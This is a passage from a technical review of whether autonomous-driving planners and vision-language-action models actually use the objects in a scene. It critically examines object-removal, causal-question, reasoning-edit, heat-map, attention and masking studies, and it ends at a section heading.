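$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{edited}}_t - \bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{original}}_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FD} = \lVert \bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{edited}}_T - \bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{original}}_T \rVert$$

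Average deviation (AD) measures sensitivity over the whole path, and final deviation (FD) measures it only at the end. Panda and colleagues used AD to rank the objects in each scene.

| Object | Number | Mean AD | Mean FD | Ranked first in its scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 1.89 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 1.42 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 1.40 m | 7.7% |
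| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 1.02 m | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.98 m | 5.0% |

Erasing large vehicles changes the planned path the most, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats them as more important, because erasing a bus also changes far more pixels than erasing a distant car. The objects with the largest effect cover 38,706 pixels on average, those ranked second cover 13,932, and those below fifth place cover fewer than 5,000. Nearby objects are larger in the image and more likely to matter for the drive, so size and relevance are hard to separate. Replacing an equally large area of wall or sky would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the edit.

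Traffic lights are the best sign that the path depends on more than an object's size, since they are small but erasing them moves the path more on average than erasing cars does. Their colour seems to matter too. Among the 119 lights whose colour Panda and colleagues could identify, erasing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. A grounded model could well behave this way, because a red light is a reason to stop. But AD and FD don't measure direction, so they don't show whether the car set off when the red light disappeared.

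Other results are less consistent with good grounding. Fire hydrants have a higher mean AD than trucks, though there are only 17 hydrants. In one scene, the most influential object is a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who has already crossed the road has more influence than one stepping into the car's path. Removing an object brings the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3 percent of cases, about the rate expected if the path moved at random.

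The ranks also change when only the random seed changes. Across three runs, just 39.7 percent of top-three objects stay in the top three. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on many objects together rather than any single one. Some of the variation could be randomness in the generated paths. Comparing two sets of paths from the *same* image would give the AD when nothing has changed, and without that figure the many small deviations are difficult to interpret. The tests also gave the model one still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked, whereas it normally gets several frames from several cameras.

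A more basic weakness of removal tests is that they can miss a relevant object when something else requires the same plan. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left at a T-junction that has to give way to two approaching vehicles. Erasing either vehicle changes nothing, because the car still has to wait for the other, so a removal test would class both as irrelevant. If the light at our junction were red, erasing the van would likewise leave the correct plan unchanged. Panda and colleagues picked the most crowded frame of each scene, where there is most likely to be more than one reason for the same plan.

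Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore start from an empty road and add one object at a time. They tested Autoware, a conventional open-source driving system, and gave its planner the true positions of objects instead of images. When the car approached a junction at 50 kilometres per hour, adding a vehicle about to cross its path moved the five-second plan by 6.1 metres on average, while adding one that stopped and gave way did not change it.

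The 6.1 metres correspond to steady braking at about 1.5 metres per second squared, so even a moderate response to a relevant vehicle produces a large displacement. Alpamayo's average of 0.35 metres for cars is not directly comparable, because it includes many parked and distant cars that should have no effect. The largest value for a single car was 7.8 metres, so a few cars can evidently change Alpamayo's path a great deal, though they are not necessarily the ones that should.

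### From the erased object to the path

Panda and colleagues also traced the effect of each removal through the network by comparing the vectors it computed for the original and edited images. They call these internal measurements "white-box" results, and the path measurements, which treat the model as a closed system, "black-box" results. In the language model, the vectors stayed almost identical for the first 15 of its 36 layers. After that, they diverged most for buses and trucks, the classes whose removal also moved the path most.

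Agreement was much looser for individual objects. Panda and colleagues measured how much removing an object changed the last token before the path decoder and the accuracy of the model's best path. They split both measures at the median. Both changes were large in 33 percent of cases and small in another 33 percent. In 17 percent, the token change was large but the accuracy change was small, and in the remaining 17 percent it was the reverse.

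If the two measures were unrelated, each group would contain 25 percent of cases and the measures would agree in 50 percent. They agree in 66 percent, so the internal change predicts the effect on accuracy only moderately well. Panda and colleagues conclude that some objects influence the path without going through the last token, and that the decoder greatly amplifies tiny differences. Both are possible, but random variation between generated paths could also explain some of the cases in which the accuracy changed and the token did not.

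### Blank cameras and inserted vehicles

Comparing two tests of Alpamayo-R1 gives the clearest hint of uneven grounding. When Manalu and colleagues blanked its cameras, the end of its planned path moved by 9.44 metres on average. When Park and Shim pasted a vehicle in front of the car, the end moved by 0.12 metres. The path appears to depend heavily on having an image but hardly at all on an obstacle in it.

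Much of this difference comes from how the two teams measured it. The first path lasts 6.4 seconds and the second only 3. A steady difference in acceleration produces a displacement that grows with the square of time, so 9.44 metres at 6.4 seconds corresponds to

$$9.44 \cdot \left(\frac{3}{6.4}\right)^2 \approx 2.1 \text{ metres}$$

at 3 seconds. The remaining gap between 2.1 and 0.12 metres is still large, but Manalu and colleagues measured distance regardless of direction, whereas Park and Shim averaged signed changes, so longer and shorter plans cancel out. For Park and Shim's own model, this cancellation hid more than half of the movement. Nobody has published the unsigned figure for Alpamayo-R1.

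The studies also used different images. Manalu and colleagues used NVIDIA's own dataset, while Park and Shim used nuScenes, whose cameras are arranged differently from those Alpamayo trained on. Sometimes a model should not respond to a pasted vehicle, and part of its response to a blank frame may only reflect that the frame is unfamiliar.

Another reason for caution is that Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but additional training, responds clearly to realistic hazards in *ReactBench-AD*. Unfamiliar data does not seem to be the main reason for Alpamayo-R1's weak response, since Alpamayo 1.5 gained about as much from an inserted car in NAVSIM scenes as in NVIDIA's. The additional training may have helped, or a properly rendered car may draw a stronger response than a pasted picture.

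AutoVLA provides stronger evidence of uneven visual grounding. Blanking its cameras moved its planned path by about 2.5 metres on average in two datasets. Yet when Theodoridis and colleagues put a realistic stationary car in its way, two seconds ahead and in the kind of scene it had trained on, only 3.3 percent more of its plans were safe. Neither a crude edit nor an irrelevant object can explain such a small increase. However, the two tests used different scenes and possibly different versions of the model.

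Even so, the comparison doesn't show that AutoVLA relies on pixels and disregards content, because a blank frame removes the road along with everything else. A model that used its cameras to follow lanes and bends, but had hardly ever needed to brake for an obstacle in training, would produce the same two results. It would respond to the road layout but not to the obstacles on it. Earlier results give this explanation some support. The cameras influenced Alpamayo 1.5's sideways movement relatively more than its speed, and MemoryDrivoR scored well on NAVSIM with a stored view of the road and no view of the traffic. Editing a bend into a straight road, in the same scenes that *ReactBench-AD* uses for its obstacles, would test the explanation directly.

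## Do models use what the objects in a scene mean for the drive?

A car should brake for a pedestrian in its path in almost any scene, but what most other objects mean for the drive depends on the traffic lights, the lanes, the other road users and the car's route. Chembu and colleagues capture this with their three roles. An object is active if it has affected the car's present motion, dormant if one small change could make it do so, and a distractor otherwise.

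In the junction example, the green light is active when the car drives on because of it. The pedestrian on the kerb is dormant only if they are moving towards the road.

These roles can change while the image stays the same. A vehicle to the left may be dormant while the car is going straight but active if the car has to change lanes to the left. The relations between objects also matter, and they can differ between scenes that contain the same objects in the same places. Suppose the light is red and a van is standing between the car and the stop line. If the light turned green, a van that had been waiting for it would move off and the car could go on, but the car would still have to stop if the van had broken down.

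### Thirteen models answer questions about causes

Chembu and colleagues collected 3,189 short samples from nuScenes drives. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that also processes images, used the camera views, a top-down map and the recorded motion of road users to list which objects affected the car and one another. Human reviewers corrected 46 percent of these lists, mostly by changing an object's role. The most common change was from cause to distractor. The team then picked a varied set of 815 samples for the questions.

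People do not always agree on the roles either. Two annotators independently labelled 50 samples, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 for distractors and 0.87 for active objects, but only 0.63 for dormant ones. It is hard to judge from a few images whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

The lists for the 815 samples led to 7,285 questions, of which 83.3 percent have a yes-or-no answer and the rest have four options. Some require the model to identify what is constraining the car, and others to work out what would change if an object were absent or behaved differently. Random guessing would score

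$$0.833 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.167 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 45.8\%$$

The answers seem reliable. An annotator who had not seen the official answers disagreed with only 3 of a sample of 365.

The test covered ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The path error in the last column is the average distance from the human path over three seconds in the original scene.

| Model | All questions | Active | Dormant | Distractor | Path error |
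|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA (7B) | 69.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 71.7% | 1.27 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 3.97 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 30.3% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.10 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 65.9% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 0.68 m |
| ReCogDrive | 54.3% | 69.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 1.19 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 56.6% | 41.8% | 47.6% | 5.43 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 50.6% | 32.1% | 34.5% | 2.91 m |
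| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 30.7% | 32.7% | 1.31 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 44.7% | 34.2% | 26.2% | 4.65 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 30.9% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 5.39 m |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 1.79 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 73.5% | 3.68 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (general) | 62.9% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 64.3% | 7.71 m |

Even the best model gets almost three questions in ten wrong, and four of the driving VLAs do worse than guessing. Some of these errors may have little to do with how well the models understand causes, because any answer the scoring software cannot read counts as wrong. ORION scored zero on every multiple-choice question, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to its answer format. It scored 68.7 percent on the yes-or-no questions.

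On average, the driving VLAs do 6.8 percentage points better on active objects than on distractors, while the general models do 6.5 points worse. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving training makes models treat eye-catching but irrelevant objects as causes. ORION's format problem lowers its scores most on active objects, because they have more of the multiple-choice questions. Without ORION, the gap for driving VLAs grows to 12.9 points. The gap for general models comes from only three models and mostly reflects Qwen3-VL-8B.

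A bigger problem is that some models may favour one answer. In one type of yes-or-no question, the model has to reject the claim that an irrelevant object caused the car's behaviour. In another, two objects each explain the car's behaviour, and the model has to recognise that knowing about one makes the other less necessary. SimLingo got 14.3 percent of the first type right and 72.5 percent of the second, while ORION got 94.1 and 12.1 percent. Across all 13 models, the two scores correlate at about −0.9.

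A model that understood causes poorly should score near 50 percent on both types. A score of 14 percent means it usually gives the wrong answer. A bias toward "yes" or toward "no" would produce this pattern if the two types usually have opposite correct answers. Chembu and colleagues suspect such a bias in the second type, but it could also explain much of the gap between active objects and distractors.

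Some of the benchmark's questions already offer a way to check this. They come in pairs with the same wording, and the model must say whether removing an object would change the car's behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" for an active object and "no" for a distractor. Giving credit only when both answers are right would remove any advantage from always giving the same answer.

### Does driving training damage causal reasoning?

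Four of the driving VLAs can be compared with a general model from the same family. OpenREAD scores 2.3 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, and UniDrive-VLA scores 11.2 points below it. ReCogDrive scores 8.7 points below InternVL-3.5-8B, although ReCogDrive started from the earlier InternVL3. Alpamayo 1.5 scores 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2. Training on driving therefore seems to make models worse at these questions, but by very different amounts.

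A worse score on questions does not necessarily mean worse driving. Alpamayo 1.5's score dropped the most, yet it responded to the realistic hazards in *ReactBench-AD* far more than ReCogDrive did, despite answering many fewer questions correctly. Its training may have made it bad at answering questions without removing its ability to plan around a pedestrian.

Across the 13 models, question accuracy has almost no correlation with path error (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA has the lowest path error but ranks seventh on the questions. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Path error is also a poor measure of whether a model uses relevant objects, since models can do well on it without images. The result is a good reason not to treat correct answers as evidence of safe planning, but it can't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

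### Planning for a scene described in words

To test planning more directly, Chembu and colleagues produced 1,000 reference paths for scenes with one change, such as a different traffic light. For 209 of them, the change happens now and the model plans the next three seconds. For the other 791, the change happened in the past and the model plans from an earlier moment. Driving models do not normally train on the second format, so the paper presents it as a stress test.

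Claude Opus 4.6 chose the points on these paths because the changed scenes never happened, so no human had driven them. Software then checked the paths for collisions, lane position and plausible motion. One check limits the change in speed to 1.5 metres per second in each half-second, or 3 metres per second squared, which allows a stop for the van at the junction but not an emergency stop. A model that braked harder than the reference for a sudden hazard would receive a larger error.

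A more basic limitation of the test by Chembu and colleagues is that it changes only the text. The camera images and the ego status still come from the original scene. If the text states that the light is red but the images show a green one, a model that relies on the images will drive on, and the test will count its path as wrong. A poor result can therefore come from weak reasoning or from strong reliance on the images. Song and colleagues' false-velocity probe penalised the opposite behaviour, relying on the text over the images.

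ORION kept essentially the same path in 98.7 percent of cases, ReCogDrive in 89 percent and SimLingo in 80.4 percent. WiseAD did best, changing its path meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7 percent of cases, although it answered only 39.4 percent of the questions correctly.

A model's error can rise in the changed scene even if its path stays the same, because the reference path changes. If the human drove 30 metres and the new reference path stops after 15, an accurate model that ignores the text will be 15 metres off at the end. This is probably why ReCogDrive's error rises from 1.19 to 4.30 metres on the forward-looking tests, since its path rarely changed. Chembu and colleagues describe ReCogDrive and some other models as swerving wildly in response to the changed scene because their errors are much larger than in the original one, but the error alone doesn't show whether a model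 overreacted or ignored the text.

In their appendix, Chembu and colleagues tested which inputs the path depends on, using a single scene in which the car is accelerating straight through a green light. They hid the images, the ego history or the written reasoning from four models, separately and in combination. In some runs they also replaced the reasoning with false versions, including one in which the light had turned red and the car had to brake at once.

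None of the false versions noticeably changed the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 or OpenREAD as long as the images were available. Hiding the reasoning had little effect on either model, but hiding both the images and the reasoning caused large errors even when the ego history remained. So in this scene, both models relied much more on the images than on the written reasoning. The probe can't show whether they used the green light, because hiding the images also removes the road. It also can't show how common the pattern is, because it covers only one scene and reports results as categories such as "some deviation".

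### Perfect object detection, wrong response

A camera-based model that fails to respond to an object may not have recognised it. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) rules this out by using a planner that receives no images. Instead, the CARLA simulator gives it the type, position, size, orientation and speed of each nearby object, along with a simple map of the roads. The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by a rule-based program that had access to the simulator's internal data. It scores 92.4 on Bench2Drive, against 86.8 for the best camera-based planner in the paper's comparison, so general weakness at planning does not explain its failures.

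Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a construction site that normally blocks the car's lane. The site consists of a large traffic warning sign with cones behind it.

| Edit to the construction site | Appropriate response | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the opposite lane | Stay in lane | Swerves as if the site were still in the car's lane |
| Moved to the right, beside the road | Stay in lane | Still swerves |
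| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | Go around the sign | Continues towards the sign |

The planner had the exact position of every cone and of its own lane, but its response did not depend on where the cones were relative to the lane. It had learned a shortcut, which was to associate cones with swerving. This worked in training because the construction sites hardly varied, so a planner could copy the right manoeuvre just by detecting cones.

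A second shortcut involves the car's angle. In the training data, the rule-based program pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so a car that has turned outwards always has a clear road ahead. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four scenes where oncoming traffic blocked the way. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though the oncoming vehicles were still in the planner's input.

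In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planner slows down before the parked car has moved, probably because that arrangement of parked cars appears only in this scenario. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the planner's car to within 6 metres of the parked one, the planner planned to drive on at 36 kilometres per hour and would have hit it. On a benchmark, the early slowing could still look like good anticipation.

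The speed limit had a similar effect in a scene with a crossing pedestrian. As the limit rose from 50 to 120 kilometres per hour, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner does not receive the car's speed, and it seems to infer both the speed and the braking distance from the limit.

The construction-site results come from individual scenes, with no count of how often each failure occurs, and CARLA has far less variety than real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect similar failures in camera-based planners trained on the same data, because the shortcuts come from the data, not the input format. They are less confident about models trained on other data. Even so, their edits show that a planner given correct object-level information can still use the scene incorrectly.

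### Hiding the cause of an accident

Masking parts of an image can also test the distinction between active objects and distractors. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) fine-tuned five vision-language models, with one to seven billion parameters, on videos of traffic accidents. The models choose whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed, but do not plan a path. In the frames before each collision, Oh and Lee masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background.

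The table gives the share of cases in which masking changed a model's decision. These versions of the models were trained without the additional reasoning discussed below.

| Model | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
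| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mostly when the cause was missing. The models changed theirs about equally often whatever was missing, although two were slightly more sensitive to the cause. This test comes closer to measuring scene-level use than the questions in *CausalDriveBench* do, because the images change and a habit of giving one answer cannot explain the result.

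However, the table has no figure for how often a decision changes when nothing is masked. A model that ignored the video and chose at random, keeping its speed 70 percent of the time, slowing down 20 percent and stopping 10 percent, would change its decision in

$$1 - (0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 46\%$$

of cases. That is about the same as most of the rates in the table. If the decisions involve random sampling, much of the change may have nothing to do with the masks. Randomness could not hide a strong effect of the cause, but it could hide a moderate one.

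Oh and Lee also trained versions that first write an explanation of how the accident could have been avoided. This made the models more cautious but not more selective. When stopping was right, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose it 45.7 percent of the time, up from 21.7 percent, which would have looked like better understanding in a test containing only hazards. But when keeping its speed was right, its accuracy fell from 59.3 to 45.1 percent. In normal videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69 percent of the time, up from 25 percent.

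A separate experiment with planned paths, using the OmniDrive dataset, showed a similar shift. In 1,676 samples, the human driver's path moved at least half a metre sideways. A model trained without this kind of reasoning planned such a movement in 18.9 percent of them, compared with 5.6 percent for a model trained with it. Straight driving is so common in the data that a model can lower its average error by planning fewer turns, even if it misses more of the turns that the road or traffic requires.

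### Turning a green light red

Changing a traffic light from green to red alters only a few pixels but reverses what the car should do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested this edit on a small end-to-end planner without a language model. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction. The researchers changed the light with an image-editing model and kept the other two inputs the same.

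In the scene shown, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In a second scene, adding a stop sign shortened the path. Both changes were toward slowing or stopping, as they should be, and the ego status cannot explain either one. Panda and colleagues had already found that erasing a red light moved Alpamayo's path more than erasing a green one, but their measure did not show which way the path moved. The new examples count against any general claim that end-to-end planners ignore what a scene means.

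These are only two scenes, though. Gagvani and colleagues chose them as representative examples and did not report how often the planned path responded correctly. The tests were also open-loop, and a driving VLA might behave differently.

It is also unclear whether the planner used the rule or only the colour. In ordinary driving data, a red patch high in the image predicts stopping, so a planner could learn to brake for red without learning which lane a light controls. To test this, an experimenter could switch to red a light that applies only to a neighbouring turning lane, or add a stop sign that faces a side road. A planner that used the traffic rules would keep going, while one that had learned only the link between red and stopping would brake. Repainting the arrow on the car's own lane would be a stricter test, because it can change which light applies to the car without altering any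 light, sign or vehicle.

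## Can explanations and internal signals show what a model relies on?

Most evidence from a model's explanations and internal signals is less direct than it looks. Many driving VLAs write an explanation for each plan, and researchers can also inspect a network through heat maps, attention weights and probes. Reading causes from these sources would be much easier than editing images, which is laborious and tests only one possible cause per edit.

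### Editing the written reasoning

A model that writes "stop for the van" may be stopping because of that reasoning, or it may produce the sentence and the path separately. To find out, Manalu and colleagues let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model plan a path from there. They kept the images, ego status and other inputs the same.

Three of the edits change the content. A language model rewrites the decision (for example, turning "nudge left" into "nudge right"), a template negates it, or a decision from another scene replaces it. The other two remove the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

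Even harmless rewording can shift a network's output, so Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}},\, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own reasoning, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. The table gives the average $\Delta_T$ as a percentage of how far the same model's path moves when its cameras go blank.

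| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 19.0 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 25.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| ORION, nuScenes | 7.4 | 8.0 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 6.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.2 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 |

Manalu and colleagues report averages across AutoVLA and ORION of 3.26 percent for the content edits and 15.65 percent for deletion and filler. These averages seem to count AutoVLA twice, once per dataset, but weighting the two models equally changes them only to about 3 and 14 percent. The presence of normal text therefore affects these models' paths more than its content does. However, missing text may change the paths partly because an empty reasoning slot is as unusual for the network as a blank camera frame.

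Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Editing the content of its text has effects of 14.48 to 19.46 percent, while deleting the text makes almost no difference. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture but no reinforcement learning, responds strongly only to edits that rewrite the decision.

Even Alpamayo 1.5's largest response is modest. Rewriting the decision moves the end of its path 2.09 metres further than paraphrasing does. A sideways shift of that size would be enough to turn a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, but a shift along the road would take only a 0.1 metres per second squared difference in acceleration over 6.4 seconds.

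A stronger response to the edited text is not necessarily better, because the text contradicts the images. If the text describes a clear road but the images still show the van in the lane, a visually grounded model should stop. A model that followed the text would be relying on its stated reasoning, but its visual grounding would be poor. A weak response means that the explanation is a poor guide to what caused the path. The cause could be the images, as it seemed to be in the single scene where Chembu and colleagues falsified the reasoning, or ego status.

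The test isn't possible for some models. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its path decoder doesn't receive the reasoning, and Impromptu-VLA because it fills in a fixed template instead of explaining the scene.

### Does the path go the way the text says?

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited reasoning with the accompanying path. For every scene in which the reasoning stated a move to the left or right, they checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes and 66 of 74 NVIDIA scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

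Road curvature could explain much of this mismatch. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that simply follows its lane for a distance $x$ ends up to one side of its starting direction by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{x^2}{2R}$$

At 10 metres per second, an Alpamayo path is 64 metres long. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends about 4 metres to the left. If the model nudges half a metre to the right to pass a parked truck, the path still ends on the left, and the test counts a contradiction. The car may also have moved back to the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

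The Alpamayo examples that Manalu and colleagues give are nudges of this kind. AutoVLA's left and right paths end 7.06 metres apart at the median. Many of its statements are therefore probably about turns, which are too large for a bend in the road to obscure their direction. If nearly all of Alpamayo's statements described nudges, and roads bent left and right equally often, the match rate could be close to 50 percent even if every nudge went in the stated direction.

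The median gap between Alpamayo 1.5's left and right paths is only 0.01 metres, but this may not rule out the explanation. Bends in opposite directions should roughly cancel out and leave the nudges visible, but with about 77 scenes per direction, chance alone could easily shift the gap by a metre if bends spread the endpoints by about 5 metres.

The text edits could settle this. When a rewrite changes "nudge left" to "nudge right", the road stays the same, so its curvature cancels out when one path is subtracted from the other. The sign of the remaining sideways difference would show whether the path shifts in the direction the text states.

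The text can still show that information about an object has reached the language model. It did so in the tests with erased and inserted objects, even though the path did not always change to match.

### Heat maps

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affect an output. Park and Shim used GradCAM, which works on the feature maps inside a network. Each map $A^k$ records how strongly feature $k$ is active at every image position. GradCAM calculates how much a chosen score $y$ would rise if the feature became slightly stronger, averages this over all $N$ positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and adds up the weighted maps:

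$$S_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Park and Shim measured the share of $S$ that falls on vehicles and pedestrians in nuScenes front-camera images (first column below). The second column, average precision, measures how well the map ranks road-user pixels above the rest. The third is the overlap between road users and the highest-valued fifth of the map, divided by the total area they cover.

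| Model | Share on road users | Average precision | Overlap of hottest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.178 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| OpenDriveVLA | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.105 |
| Park and Shim's own model | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.145 |

If road users cover a tenth of the average image, a map unrelated to them would score about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07. Impromptu-VLA's scores are so close to this baseline that its map may be unrelated to road users. Under the same assumption, the other three would be clearly above chance.

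Overlap with objects doesn't prove that the path depends on them. OpenDriveVLA has a higher share on road users than Alpamayo-R1, yet its path responded even less to the vehicle that Park and Shim pasted into the road. Their model's share is 31 percent higher than OpenDriveVLA's, but its average response to the pasted vehicle was about 17 times as large.

One reason is that a share doesn't show the overall size of the effect. Even when a model's path barely depends on the image, vehicles can account for a quarter of that dependence. The score also doesn't distinguish the parked car from the van, and it excludes lane markings, kerbs and traffic lights, all of which a driver needs.

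Another problem is that Park and Shim used the log-probability of the *human* path as $y$. If the human stopped for the van but the model plans to drive on, the heat map could still highlight the van, because a stronger signal from the van would make stopping slightly more probable. A map for the model's own path would be more informative about why the model drives on.

### Attention weights

Attention weights, which set how a network mixes its tokens, seem to rank those tokens by importance. Song and colleagues used them to compare the importance of image and text inputs.

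Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with the actual effect of removing objects. They used PlanT 2.0, the planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, which makes it possible to delete an object cleanly. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in planned speed, $\Delta v$, and the average displacement of the path, ADE:

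$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

An object is relevant if $R$ is above 1. PlanT 2.0's plan changes a little when the same objects appear in a different order. The two thresholds come from a control that measured these changes, 99 percent of which were below the thresholds. Panda and colleagues' removal study lacked this control.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez selected objects by ranking them by attention and cutting the list where attention dropped sharply from one object to the next. The table shows their results with attention summed over the whole network.

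| Road | Relevant objects found, if there is one | Relevant objects found, if there are two | Selected objects that are relevant, if one is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter cutoff than the others, so no single cutoff achieves both sets of figures. When two objects are relevant, attention typically identifies one of them. On straight roads, about three-quarters of the objects it selects have no relevant effect on the plan.

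Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this comes from training. PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed based on the vehicle ahead, and it attends to that vehicle even when the vehicle doesn't currently matter. In one junction scene, the model gives the most attention to a vehicle ahead that is leaving the junction and negligible attention to a vehicle crossing the car's path.

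The comparison may somewhat understate how well attention identifies relevant objects. Removing objects one at a time misses a relevant object when another requires the same plan, as in the T-junction example, and an object that slows the car by 1 metre per second falls below the threshold. Still, neither problem explains why attention misses half the objects in scenes where two of them change the plan.

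Attention is probably harder to interpret in a driving VLA than in PlanT 2.0, which starts with one token per object. In a VLA, attention to the image token for a patch of road could also pass on information about a van elsewhere in the image.

### Hiding parts of the image

Another approach is to hide regions of the image and see whether the plan survives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, applied it to three end-to-end planners without language models: BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They divided the six camera images into small regions and scored each set of regions $S$ in two ways:

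$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the path planned from all regions $V$, $\hat{y}(S)$ is the path when only $S$ is visible, and $\hat{y}(V \setminus S)$ is the path when only $S$ is hidden. A set is sufficient if the planner produces nearly the same path from it alone, and necessary if hiding it changes the path a lot. Both scores matter because, for a planner that ignores its cameras, every set of regions is perfectly sufficient, even an empty one, but none is necessary.

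The method adds whichever region improves the combined score most, first among large groups of regions and then within each group. Because the resulting map explains the model's own path and comes from changing the input, it is better evidence of what the model uses than GradCAM or attention. But images with most regions hidden are unlike those the planner was trained on, so part of the effect may again come from the disturbance rather than from what the regions show.

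Yang and colleagues then asked whether the shape of the map could be used to predict a bad plan. They expected more risk when a planner relies on a small area or a single camera. They measured how concentrated each map is across all six images, how spread out it is within each image, and how unevenly it is divided among the cameras.

Together, these three numbers predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one 77 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Scores based on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene reached only 55 to 64 percent, so the maps contain more than a measure of how crowded the road is. The result held on scenes that Yang and colleagues had not used to fit the score.

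The score is less useful for finding the plans furthest from the human path, since its correlation with that distance is about 0.30. When Yang and colleagues used it to flag the riskiest tenth of plans in new scenes, they caught 40 to 42 percent of the worst tenth, four times the rate of random flagging. More than half of the plans they flagged were not in the worst tenth. Computing a map also takes 3 to 21 minutes per sample, depending on the planner.

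A concentrated map isn't necessarily a bad sign. At the junction, the plan should depend mostly on the van. The three numbers describe how the planner's reliance is spread, but not what is in the regions it relies on, so a planner that focuses on the van can score the same as one that focuses on a bright patch of wall.

### What a probe can read

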